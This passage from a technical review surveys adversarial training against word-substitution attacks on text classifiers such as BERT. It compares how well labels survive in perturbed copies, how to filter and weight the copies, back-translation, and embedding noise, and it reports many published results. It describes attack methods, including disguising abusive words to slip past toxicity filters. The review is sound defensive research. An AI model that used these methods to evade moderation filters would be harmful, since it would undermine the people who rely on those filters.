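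The full RSMI also uses some randomness. When its first round of predictions does not agree clearly enough, it masks further random selections of the high-gradient words. This step raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 64% to 74.1%, and Moon and colleagues say it makes the best direction of attack harder to estimate. Part of RSMI's lead over augmentation may therefore also come from confusing the attacker. A classifier trained on refilled copies always gives the same scores for the same text, so its accuracy under attack does not benefit from randomness.

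## Checking the labels and mixing the copies into training

Nobody checks thousands of perturbed copies by hand, so a defender who reuses the original labels has to assume they are still correct. Several groups have asked people to read samples of attacked texts, and every group found some labels that no longer fit.

### How often the label survives

For *TCAB*, five crowd workers read each of 5,581 attacked texts. They judged that the label had survived in 68.9% of the texts aimed at BERT and 65.4% of those aimed at RoBERTa. One attack had changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" in a negative review. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the attacked ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors. The lowest figures come from a small check on financial news in *A Constraint-Enforcing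 Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), where the label survived in 59% of texts from one attack and 50% from another. The same paper warns that studies measure these rates in different ways.

Stricter rules on word swaps help keep the labels correct. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tightened their rules after seeing that TextFooler's allowed "compelling" to become "unconvincing" in a review. They changed at most 10% of the words, kept the part of speech, and used an encoder to compare each changed sentence with the original. They also rejected any swap that made the text much less probable under the language model GPT-2. Graduate students in language processing then labelled samples of 50 to 100 texts per task. The third task, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

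| Task | Correct on originals | Correct on random swaps | Correct on swaps chosen by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SST2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

Readers did worst on the swaps an attack had chosen, although the random swaps came from the same permitted list. This is probably because an attack keeps only the texts that change the classifier's answer. Suppose a list of synonyms yields 100 altered reviews, and the swaps reverse the correct label of 10. A good classifier changes its answer correctly on 9 of those 10 and mistakenly on 9 of the other 90. The attack keeps these 18 reviews, so half of them have the wrong label, compared with 10% of all the altered reviews.

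### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge meaning instead of labels in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They studied attacks on BERT by TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE, and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. For each attack, the workers saw 100 word swaps, highlighted in a short stretch of the surrounding text, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share of valid swaps was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

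An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attacked text as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share v of swaps is valid and a share p(i) of the attacked texts contains i swaps, the share of valid texts is about

$$\sum_i p(i)\,v^i$$

If each TextFooler swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over the actual numbers of swaps, the estimated share of valid texts was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, with the other two attacks in between. By this estimate, 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

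The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate favor the attacks, since readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The cut-off has the opposite effect, because a swap that readers feel neutral about counts as a failure.

A perturbed copy can change the meaning of the original as long as the label still fits, so these figures don't imply that 96% of the copies have wrong labels. Replacing "moving" with "watchable" in "This moving film has superb acting" changes the meaning, but the review is still positive. In the studies above, the original label no longer fit anywhere from a few per cent of copies, under strict rules, to half.

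Hauser and colleagues also found that the sentence comparison in TextFooler's code checks each new version of a text against the previous one, not the original, so a copy can drift far from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original, the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

### Training on loose synonyms anyway

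Hauser and colleagues showed that most attacked texts change meaning, then trained BERT on similar texts. For each batch, they use the gradient to find the 40% of words that matter most, and replace each of these except function words with a random word whose similarity to it is above 0.5. Less similar words get a higher chance, in proportion to one minus the similarity, because attacks also tend to use them. For three candidates with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the chances are 11%, 33% and 56%. They add the perturbed batch to the original one, so half the training texts are copies. They do not check the copies' labels or test whether the copies fool the classifier.

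A second step, post-processing, runs at prediction time. The program makes eight versions of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, and adds up the label scores.

| Defence | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, TextFooler's success rate | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 84.99% | 97.31% | 90.47% |
| Augmentation | 94.82% | 52.37% | 97.10% | 29.79% |
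| Augmentation and post-processing | 93.84% | 3.93% | 96.59% | 4.37% |
| Post-processing only | 87.89% | 10.32% | 94.50% | 6.07% |

The attack success rates below 5% are probably too low, because Hauser and colleagues attacked the classifier on its own and then applied post-processing to the texts that had fooled it. A real attacker would query the whole system, and they acknowledge that they did not test this.

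Augmentation alone had almost no effect on clean accuracy, even though such loose swaps must have made some labels wrong. This may be because the program picks replacements at random, whereas an attack favours cases in which the classifier was right to change its answer.

### Counting the wrong labels

Suppose a defender adds 2,000 copies to 10,000 training texts, and 30% of the copies are mislabelled, close to the rate in *TCAB*. Then 600 of the 12,000 texts, or 5%, have wrong labels. If the defender adds one copy of every original instead, 3,000 of the 20,000 texts, or 15%, have wrong labels.

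These errors probably do more harm than an annotator's random mistakes. They occur in texts where a decisive word has changed, so they teach the classifier to ignore words such as "enthusiastic" that should affect its answer.

Some researchers use clean accuracy to check the labels. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that clean accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points after training on the copies, and concludes that most copies had kept their labels. This is a reasonable way to detect severe labeling problems, but clean accuracy could easily stay within that range even if 5% of the labels were wrong.

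### Copies that stop short of the decision boundary

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused this kind of failure in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* by fine-tuning a model only on adversarial copies of the SST2 film reviews. The classifier learned the copies almost perfectly but labelled only about 15% of the clean test sentences correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so it had learned something close to the reverse of the task.

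The reversal makes sense because each adversarial copy is a text that an ordinary classifier gets wrong, so it looks like an example of the opposite label. Hauser and colleagues noticed that attacks often insert words that are more frequent in texts with another label. A classifier trained only on such copies can learn that words typical of negative reviews indicate a positive review.

The remedy is to undo the last word that the attack changed. This moves the text back across the decision boundary, so the classifier labels it correctly again. In the invented review from the first section, the attack ended with "This affecting film has resplendent acting", at a 0.41 probability of "positive". Restoring "moving" in place of "affecting" raises the probability to 0.58. The copy is still hard for the classifier, with a loss of 0.54 compared with 0.03 for the original. Zhu, Gu and colleagues call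 such copies friendly, and a classifier trained only on them labelled about 93% of the clean test sentences correctly.

Part of that recovery may be trivial, because undoing an attack that changed only one word gives back the original text. Xu and colleagues found that about half of TextFooler's adversarial examples on film reviews had only one changed word, so a large share of the friendly copies may have been originals.

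Defenders normally train on originals and copies together, and then ordinary copies do much less harm. These are BERT's results on 872 SST2 sentences, with and without FreeLB++, the embedding noise described earlier:

| Copies added | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextBugger | Clean accuracy with FreeLB++ | Accuracy under TextBugger with FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 38.5% | 93.4% | 47.4% |
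| Ordinary | 92.2% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| Friendly | 92.7% | 44.4% | 92.7% | 53.8% |

Without noise, ordinary copies lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, or two sentences. With noise, they lowered it by 2.5 points, while friendly copies lowered it by 0.7. This fits the geometric explanation, since noise pushes copies that are already across the boundary further from the correct side. Zhu, Gu and colleagues made their friendly copies only once and acknowledge that the boundary moves during training, so a copy may not remain friendly.

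### Filtering the copies

A defender can also try to remove the mislabelled copies. In the invented example, a filter that removed 80% of the 600 mislabelled copies and 10% of the 1,400 good ones would leave 120 wrong labels in 11,380 texts, or about 1%. It is difficult to find a filter that detects wrong labels.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, built an anomaly detector, a BERT classifier that separates altered texts from natural ones. They trained it first on texts altered in the style of an attack, whether or not the changes fooled a model, and then on real adversarial examples. On MR reviews, it flagged 80.2% of TextFooler's texts and 3.8% of the unaltered ones. On SST2, the figures were 90.6% and 18.9%. Most attacks failed when they had to evade the detector. On MR, TextFooler's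 success rate fell from 80.5% to 35.2%, and BERT-Attack's from 84.7% to 13.9%.

Wang, Bao and colleagues keep the flagged copies. For each training text, they repeat random synonym swaps until the detector flags the result as unnatural, and they train on that version because it adds more variety. BERT's clean accuracy on MR was 86.4% without copies, 87.1% with unselected copies and 88.3% with flagged ones. Stronger models gained less, with ELECTRA improving by 0.2 points over unselected copies. They did not report whether flagged copies improved accuracy under attack.

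The detector would be a poor filter for labels in any case, because it measures how natural a text is, not whether its label still fits. One example is a sentence that praises a film for how closely it matched "the spirit of a man and his work". TextFooler changed that phrase to "the esprit of a fella and his cooperate", and the detector scored the altered sentence as 98.7% anomalous. A paraphrasing attack produced "There's rarely a film of a man and his job", which scored 0.4%. This paraphrase no longer praises the film, but filtering by naturalness would keep it with the label "positive".

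Another common filter discards a copy when a classifier trained on the originals disagrees with its label. *PromptAug* (2025), a study of generated training data for classifying online conflict, notes that this fails when the classifier is weak. The problem is worse with adversarial copies, which are designed to be misclassified. If the defender uses the attacked classifier as the filter, it will reject every copy that fooled it and keep only those that don't cross its decision boundary, like the friendly ones.

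The other usual check is how similar each copy is to the original. According to *Filtering with Confidence* (2025), many current pipelines first drop obviously poor texts and then keep those most similar to the real examples, although copies that are too similar add little variety. For ordinary augmentation of imbalanced data, *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) favours keeping the classes intact over adding variety, but its benchmark does not cover adversarial copies.

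### Making the copies once or remaking them

Ivgi and Berant compared copies made once, before the final training run, with copies remade against the current model at every training step. In the second case, half of each batch is originals and half is fresh copies. They also tried random copies, drawn from the permitted synonym swaps without consulting the classifier. The table shows the results for BERT on IMDB, where the attackers were TextFooler and a more thorough search of their own:

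| Copies | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time, relative to no copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1 |
| Eight random copies per text, made once | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8 |
| One adversarial copy per text, made once | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60 |
| Adversarial copies, remade at every step | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271 |

Remaking the copies gave by far the best protection, but it would stretch a one-hour training run to more than 11 days. Random copies gave more protection than a single adversarial copy and took less than a seventh of the time. Random character changes had hardly helped against HotFlip, but here the random copies are made from the same list of swaps that the attacker uses.

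Remaking the copies matters less for short texts. On SST2, accuracy under attack was 80.5% without copies, 84.6% with adversarial copies made once and 85.3% with remade ones. Under Ivgi and Berant's rules, an average SST2 sentence has only about 28 permitted versions, compared with roughly 2 × 10^64 for an IMDB review, so remaking the copies can find few new ones.

In Hauser and colleagues' study, ordinary fine-tuning on AG News took 19 minutes. Training with their random synonym copies took five and a half hours, and TextFooler then succeeded in 52.4% of its attacks. With TextFooler copies made once, training took 45 hours and the success rate was 56.2%. With copies remade during training, it took 160 hours and the success rate was 34.5%. Remaking the copies lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. On Yelp the random copies gave the best protection, but training with remade copies ran for only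 five epochs there and had not converged. Yoo and Qi's schedule for A2T, which makes new copies once per epoch, is a compromise between making copies once and remaking them throughout training.

### The weight and the share of the copies

The defender also has to decide how much the copies should count. A common form of the loss, written out by Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, is

$$\alpha\,L(\text{original}) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\text{copy})$$

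When α is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and when α is 0, the classifier trains only on copies. The copies have more influence than their weight alone would give them, because their losses are larger. For the invented review, the loss is 0.03 on the original and 0.89 on the altered version, so at equal weights the copy contributes 97% of the total loss.

Nguyen and Le also report results at both extremes, averaged over five tasks and several word-level attacks. RoBERTa trained only on originals had an accuracy of 91.7% on clean texts and 49.7% on attacked texts. Trained only on adversarial examples, it had 55.7% on clean texts and 69.8% on attacked texts. Training on both kept most of the protection and nearly all of the clean accuracy, with 89.8% on clean texts and 65.6% on attacked texts.

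The best share of copies is less clear. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested five mixtures in a study from January 2026. Their task is not classification. The model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and the attack adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters:

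| Adversarial share of the training mix | Attacked paragraphs | Clean paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99% | 78.16% |
| 10% | 64.78% | 63.54% |
| 20% | 66.57% | 62.85% |
| 30% | 50.90% | 50.19% |
| 50% | 45.62% | 44.87% |

Mixtures with 10% to 20% adversarial data gave the best balance, although they lowered performance on clean paragraphs by about 15 points. At 30% or more, performance collapsed on both clean and attacked paragraphs. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute this to the size of the model. With 20% adversarial data, ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, improved from 68.90% to 88.43% on attacked paragraphs and from 85.46% to 89.97% on clean ones.

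Model size may not fully explain the small model's collapse at 30%. The study started from only 1,779 adversarial training examples, so raising their share means repeating them or cutting clean ones, and either could hurt a small model. The paper reports only the 20% share for the larger model, so it does not show whether a bigger model would also collapse at 30%. The larger model's gains also need checking, because the training mix involves 10,570 clean examples, exactly the size of the standard test set for clean paragraphs. If the two overlap, the clean scores are inflated.

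For classification, it is common to make copies of 20% of the training texts, but the share of copies can be higher. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) made copies from a random 20% of the training texts, and Yoo and Qi got their best results on IMDB at 20%. In experiments by Ivgi and Berant and by Hauser and colleagues, half of the training texts were copies, and clean accuracy hardly changed when the copies were random swaps or obeyed strict rules.

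A group's influence on training grows with both its share of the examples and the weight given to each one. In one experiment, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tripled the weight of examples containing a negation. These examples made up 38.5% of the training set but carried 65% of the total weight. In the invented case above, tripling the weight of the 2,000 copies would raise the influence of the 600 wrong labels from 5% to about 11%.

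### Three ways to protect clean accuracy

Other methods change how the copies enter training, or how the finished classifier uses what it learned from them. AMDA, also known as MixADA, blends training examples. It comes from Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. Nguyen and Le's ADPMIXUP blends two sets of learned parameters. ADFAR, by Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, handles suspicious inputs separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and then accuracy on attacked texts:

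| Method and test | No defence | Ordinary adversarial copies | The method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMDA: BERT, SST2, TextFooler | 91.27%, 2.97% | 90.50%, 9.01% | 92.15%, 17.35% |
| ADPMIXUP: RoBERTa, five tasks, word-level attacks | 91.7%, 49.7% | 89.8%, 65.6% | 91.6%, 71.4% |
| ADFAR: BERT, MR, TextFooler | 86.2%, 16.9% | 85.6%, 34.6% | 86.6%, 66.0% |

**AMDA** takes two training examples at random, which can be originals or adversarial copies, and interpolates both their representations and their labels:

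$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Words can't be averaged, so the program mixes the vectors in one of BERT's upper layers. For example, if λ is 0.7, mixing a positive original with the vector (0.8, 0.2) and a negative copy with the vector (0.2, 0.6) gives (0.62, 0.32), with a label of 70% positive. The classifier trains on these mixtures as well as on the originals and copies. Si and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy holds up because the mixtures lie closer to ordinary data than the copies do.

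The gains vary a great deal. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 12.50% with ordinary copies to 51.84% with AMDA, while BERT's rose from 3.07% to 17.42%. BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 97.75% to 96.72%, a difference of only five reviews out of 488. If a copy has the wrong label, mixing spreads the error over more examples in a weaker form rather than correcting it.

**ADPMIXUP** trains two adapters, which are small modules added to a fixed model, one on clean texts and one on adversarial examples. For each incoming text it averages their parameters, using a weight β for the clean adapter. The weight depends on entropy, a measure of how unsure a prediction is. If H is the clean adapter's entropy on the new text, and the other two terms are the highest and lowest entropies on a sample of clean training texts, the first estimate of the weight is

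$$\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}$$

Suppose the entropy of the clean texts ranges from 0.05 to 0.69. The invented review, at 97% positive, has an entropy of 0.135, so the clean adapter gets a weight of 87%. The altered review, at 41% positive, has an entropy of 0.677, and the weight falls to 2%. The method then averages this weight with a similar estimate from the adversarial adapter. Ordinary texts therefore go mostly through the clean adapter, which is why clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for RoBERTa and 0.8 for BERT. Clean accuracy also held when Nguyen and Le trained against three attacks instead of one, whereas ordinary adversarial training lost about four points.

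TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, when the classifier's confidence is usually still low. If an attacker continued until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 97%, the entropy would return to 0.135 and the first estimate would favour the clean adapter again.

**ADFAR** adds a small detector that shares one BERT model with the classifier. If the detector flags a text, ADFAR replaces about 30% of the words, rare ones first, with random synonyms that are more common, and classifies the result. Otherwise, the first prediction stands. To prepare for these replacements, the classifier trains on the originals, TextFooler copies and randomised versions of both.

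On MR, randomising every input gave a clean accuracy of 85.0% and an accuracy under attack of 72.8%. Randomising only the flagged inputs raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points, to 86.6%, but lowered accuracy under attack by 6.8 points, to 66.0%. On the sentence-pair task MNLI, clean accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 82.6%. Part of the protection may come from confusing the attacker's search, as with random masking. The detector's precision on MR was 90.1%, but Bao and colleagues measured it on a sample in which half the texts were attacks, a much larger share than most deployed classifiers receive.

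## Should the training noise resemble the attack?

Training on copies made with TextFooler prepares a classifier for that attack, but some of the best results came from training that imitates no attack. Training on random synonym swaps protected Ivgi and Berant's film-review classifier better than training on one adversarial copy of each text. FreeLB++, which adds noise to the embeddings during training, protected against TextFooler better than adversarial data augmentation did.

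The argument for noise unlike the attack has four premises:

1. The defender does not know which attack is coming.
2. A classifier trained on one attack's output learns that attack's word list and habits.
3. Broad noise, which changes texts in many different ways, makes the classifier's answer stable over a whole region around each text.
4. Attacks that nobody has seen yet fall inside that region.

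If a defender trains the film-review classifier on copies that replace "superb" with "resplendent", the classifier may learn only that "resplendent" is praise, and an attacker could still fool it with "sublime". A classifier that learned to keep the same label under any small rewording would resist both substitutions.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adds noise to the model's internal representation of the text, so nobody has to design noise for a specific attack. The paper reports 80.7% accuracy on Yelp reviews even when the attacks changed sentence structure as well as words.

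A larger region of perturbed texts contains more of the unknown attacks, but it also contains more texts whose correct label has changed. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere in the region will get those texts wrong.

Training noise can also differ from an attack in three ways, and the evidence is not the same for each. It can use different candidate words, such as "sublime" instead of "resplendent". It can choose among the same candidates with a different search method or at random. Or it can change the embeddings instead of the text.

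### What the defender knows in advance

According to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), the key limitation of adversarial training is that the defender must know the attacks beforehand, so the training mostly protects against attacks it included. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) point out that to reproduce an attack on an abusive-comment filter exactly, the defender would need the list of words that the attacker disguises, which the attacker can easily change.

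However, the defender usually knows something about the attack. As Kurita and colleagues also note, only a limited range of character changes leaves a word readable, so a defender can anticipate the kinds of change without having the list. Word-level attacks are also similar to one another. In Formento and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and TextBugger differ only in where their candidate words come from. The first premise therefore holds for the list of changes but is much weaker for the kind of attack.

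Even training noise that exactly matches the attack can recover only part of the lost performance. Kurita and colleagues built a list of 50,000 words associated with abuse from about 1.8 million labelled comments. Their attack disguises these words by scrambling the middle letters, substituting look-alike characters or using the nearest dictionary word, and it appends harmless phrases copied from the comment itself. It cut the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that BERT caught from 91.4% to 60.4%. Training on comments altered in the same way raised the share to 76.5%, recovering about half of the loss. On a smaller set of tweets, the attack cut the share from 72.1% to 34.2%, and training raised it to only 44.6%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

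They also trained a model to restore disguised words from their context. Its training noise used the same kinds of character change as the attack, but not the attacker's list. Against character changes alone, it caught 64.2% of the toxic Wikipedia comments, compared with 60.8% for BERT. A defender who can guess only the kind of change therefore gets some protection, though it was small in this test. Averaging the predictions of the two models, both trained on the attack's noise, gave 79.9% against the full attack.

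### Sharing the attacker's word list

In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues tested how much candidate words matter, using three defences that rely on synonym lists. SAFER averages predictions over many random synonym swaps, while DNE and ASCC train on mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. None of the three uses copies made by an attack, so the list is the main thing they can share with the attacker. Li and colleagues ran each defence once with its own list and once with the attacker's. For comparison, undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger.

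| Defence | Clean accuracy, own list → attacker's list | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% → 93.8% | 31.8% → 46.6% | 41.2% → 55.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% → 93.4% | 28.7% → 44.9% | 28.2% → 42.2% |
| ASCC | 92.3% → 91.4% | 28.2% → 39.0% | 37.0% → 44.2% |

Under TextFooler, the defences gained 9 to 13 points over the undefended classifier with their own synonym lists and 20 to 28 points with the attacker's list. More than half of the protection therefore depended on having the same list. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume the defender cannot see the attacker's synonyms, since nobody can control which ones an attacker uses.

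The two lists already overlapped heavily, so a wholly different list might protect even less. But part of the gain from using the attacker's list may come from that list being better. It was built from word vectors adjusted to separate antonyms, while the defenders' list came from ordinary vectors, which often place antonyms close together.

Yoo and Qi ran a cleaner comparison with two versions of their attack, A2T. The standard version takes its candidates from word vectors, while A2T-MLM takes them from BERT's predictions for the gap. The table gives the success rates of both attacks on BERT, for IMDB reviews and SNLI sentence pairs:

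| Training | IMDB, A2T | IMDB, A2T-MLM | SNLI, A2T | SNLI, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 42.9% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| With A2T copies | 12.7% | 61.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| With A2T-MLM copies | 34.5% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 37.1% |

Training on copies made by one attack protected best against that same attack. On IMDB, a fair amount of the protection carried over to the other version of the attack. On SNLI, training on A2T copies cut A2T's success rate by 38 points but A2T-MLM's by only one, although the two attacks differ only in their candidate words.

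The A2T-MLM figures need some caution because Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the attack's successes are texts whose correct label has changed. A classifier that keeps its original prediction on these texts may be insensitive to words that affect the correct label. Training on A2T-MLM copies did lower BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI, from 90.29% to 87.87%.

Yoo and Qi also tested both kinds of training against four attacks from other researchers: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO. PSO takes its replacement words from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and searches with a population of candidate texts. The attack success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. With A2T copies, PSO's success rate against BERT fell from 43.8% to 16.5% on the long IMDB reviews, while TextFooler's fell only from 91.6% to 90.6% on the short MR reviews. Long reviews may help because they contain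 more words for the training to cover.

The second premise is therefore largely right about word lists. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh found a similar problem in question answering, where a model trained on a high share of one attack's misleading sentences overfitted to that attack's patterns. To vary the training data, they made 715 more examples using paraphrases, swapped names, negations and wrong numbers.

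### Sharing the attacker's search

The search method could also affect the copies, even when the candidate words are the same. Ivgi and Berant tested this by giving every attack and every training method the same permitted synonyms. Their own attack uses best-first search, which keeps a ranked list of all the partly altered texts it has tried. Suppose one swap lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and another lowers it to 0.65. A greedy search continues only from the 0.60 version, while a best-first search can return to the 0.65 version, which may be the only one that leads to a text that fools the classifier.

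They attacked each IMDB classifier in four ways: with the worst of many random versions, TextFooler, best-first search, and a genetic search that evolves a population of texts. The table gives the accuracy under attack:

| Copies used in training | Random | TextFooler | Best-first | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| TextFooler, made once | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
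| Best-first, made once | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| Worst of many random versions, remade at every step | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| TextFooler, remade at every step | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Best-first, remade at every step | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

The results for copies made once with TextFooler fit the second premise. Training on these copies raised accuracy by 7.3 points under TextFooler but by only 2.6 under the best-first and genetic searches, and lowered it by 5.4 points under the random attack. Copies made once with best-first search protected almost as well against TextFooler and better against all the other attacks.

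The search habits mattered much less when the copies were fresh, meaning remade at every step. Fresh TextFooler copies raised accuracy by at least 8 points under all four attacks. Fresh best-first copies did at least as well as any other training under every attack, including TextFooler itself. Matching the attacker's search therefore seems unnecessary. A thorough search is more useful, but training with fresh best-first copies took nearly five times as long as with fresh TextFooler copies.

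### Back-translation

The most direct challenge to copying the attack comes from Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They compared an undefended BERT with seven kinds of training:

- **Ordinary augmentation.** SSMBA masks and refills words at random. Back-translation translates each review into another language and then back into English. A translator might turn "This moving film has superb acting" into "This touching film has excellent performances", which changes several words at once but aims to keep the meaning. Neither method uses the classifier.
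- **Adversarial copies.** These come from A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack.
- **Embedding noise.** PGD-AT trains on noisy embeddings with the original label. LDS penalises any difference between the predictions on clean and noisy embeddings.

They then attacked every classifier with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. The table gives the attack success rates, so lower is better:

| Training | TextFooler, IMDB | A2T, IMDB | BAE, IMDB | PSO, IMDB | Average, IMDB | Average, MR |
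|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.6% | 59.5% | 68.8% | 46.4% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| SSMBA | 81.3% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 41.8% | 61.0% | 60.3% |
| Back-translation | 45.9% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| A2T | 86.5% | 51.1% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| A2T-MLM | 65.3% | 43.7% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 72.8% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 30.2% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
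| LDS | 91.5% | 56.9% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| PGD-AT | 94.7% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 60.5% |

On IMDB, back-translation gave the lowest average attack success rate by more than seven points. It beat A2T training even against the A2T attack, which succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 51.1% after A2T training. It did little against PSO, where all three kinds of adversarial copies worked better. On the shorter MR reviews, A2T training had a slightly lower average than back-translation, 56.1% to 56.5%, and back-translation was clearly ahead only under TextFooler.

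Altinisik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on text gives more robustness than ordinary augmentation. Their results support this when the ordinary method is SSMBA. Back-translation, another ordinary method, beat all three kinds of adversarial copies on IMDB and came within half a point of the best on MR.

They attribute back-translation's success on IMDB to the length of the reviews, which makes it easier to produce good and varied copies. A short sentence may also come back from translation almost unchanged. Being unlike the attack cannot be the whole explanation, because SSMBA's copies are also unlike the attacks and barely helped. Back-translation may have worked better because a translation model is trained to preserve the meaning of the whole text, while a language model that refills gaps is trained only to produce plausible words.

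Back-translation also cost less in accuracy and time. The Yelp column gives the accuracy on Yelp reviews of classifiers trained on IMDB, and the last column gives the time for four epochs of fine-tuning on IMDB:

| Training | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, MR | Accuracy on Yelp | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 93.49% | 85.27% | 91.24% | 79 minutes |
| SSMBA | 93.49% | 85.24% | 91.17% | 113 minutes |
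| Back-translation | 93.44% | 84.96% | 91.50% | 211 minutes |
| A2T | 92.59% | 83.58% | 89.97% | 1,601 minutes |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70% | 83.90% | 89.15% | 1,494 minutes |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 84.61% | 90.04% | 1,495 minutes |
| LDS | 93.24% | 86.49% | 92.09% | 163 minutes |
| PGD-AT | 93.80% | 86.59% | 92.11% | 158 minutes |

Adversarial copies lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.7 points. Accuracy fell further when Altinisik and colleagues trained on MR and tested on Yelp. BERT scored 87.06% when trained on the originals, 80.41% with BERT-Attack copies, and 87.77% with back-translation. They suspect that some adversarial copies no longer match their labels and that the classifier overfits to them.

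Yoo and Qi had found nearly the opposite a year earlier. In their IMDB experiments, training on A2T copies protected against A2T far better than back-translation did. Back-translation helped in both studies, so their results differ mainly on A2T training. It lowered the attack's success rate by 30 points and raised clean accuracy on IMDB for Yoo and Qi, while for Altinisik and colleagues it lowered the success rate by only 8 points and reduced clean accuracy. This suggests an important difference in how the two groups trained their models, and Yoo and Qi were presumably better at tuning a method they had designed.

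The number of copies may also matter. Yoo and Qi made about as many back-translated copies as adversarial ones, normally 20% of the training set per epoch, while Altinisik and colleagues made one copy for every training text. Back-translation could be more efficient even if A2T is the stronger defence when tuned well, because copies made once without the classifier took about an eighth of the training time.

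### Noise in the embeddings instead of the text

Embedding noise resembles an attack least, because it never produces a text. In Altinisik and colleagues' study it gave the best clean accuracy and the worst average protection on IMDB. TextFooler succeeded on 94.7% of reviews after PGD-AT training, compared with 80.6% with no defence. But PGD-AT protected best against the A2T attack on MR, where the success rate was 20.9%, compared with 33.8% with no defence and 27.6% after training on copies generated by A2T. A2T permits fewer and closer substitutions than TextFooler, so training on small noise may prepare a classifier reasonably well for it.

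The poor results on IMDB seem to contradict the 2021 benchmark, in which embedding noise improved accuracy under TextFooler. The norm bound probably accounts for much of the difference. Altinisik and colleagues report a bound of 0.003 with three steps, less than a third of the 0.01 bound at which PGD hardly helped against TextFooler in Li and colleagues' tests. PGD worked much better in those tests with a bound of 0.1.

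This explanation has two weaknesses. A tight bound would explain why the noise failed to help, but not why TextFooler succeeded more often against the noise-trained classifier than against the undefended one. Altinisik and colleagues also in one place describe the noise as clipped to plus or minus the bound. If the limit applied to each coordinate separately, the total length of the noise could exceed 1 for a 200-word review, which would not be small.

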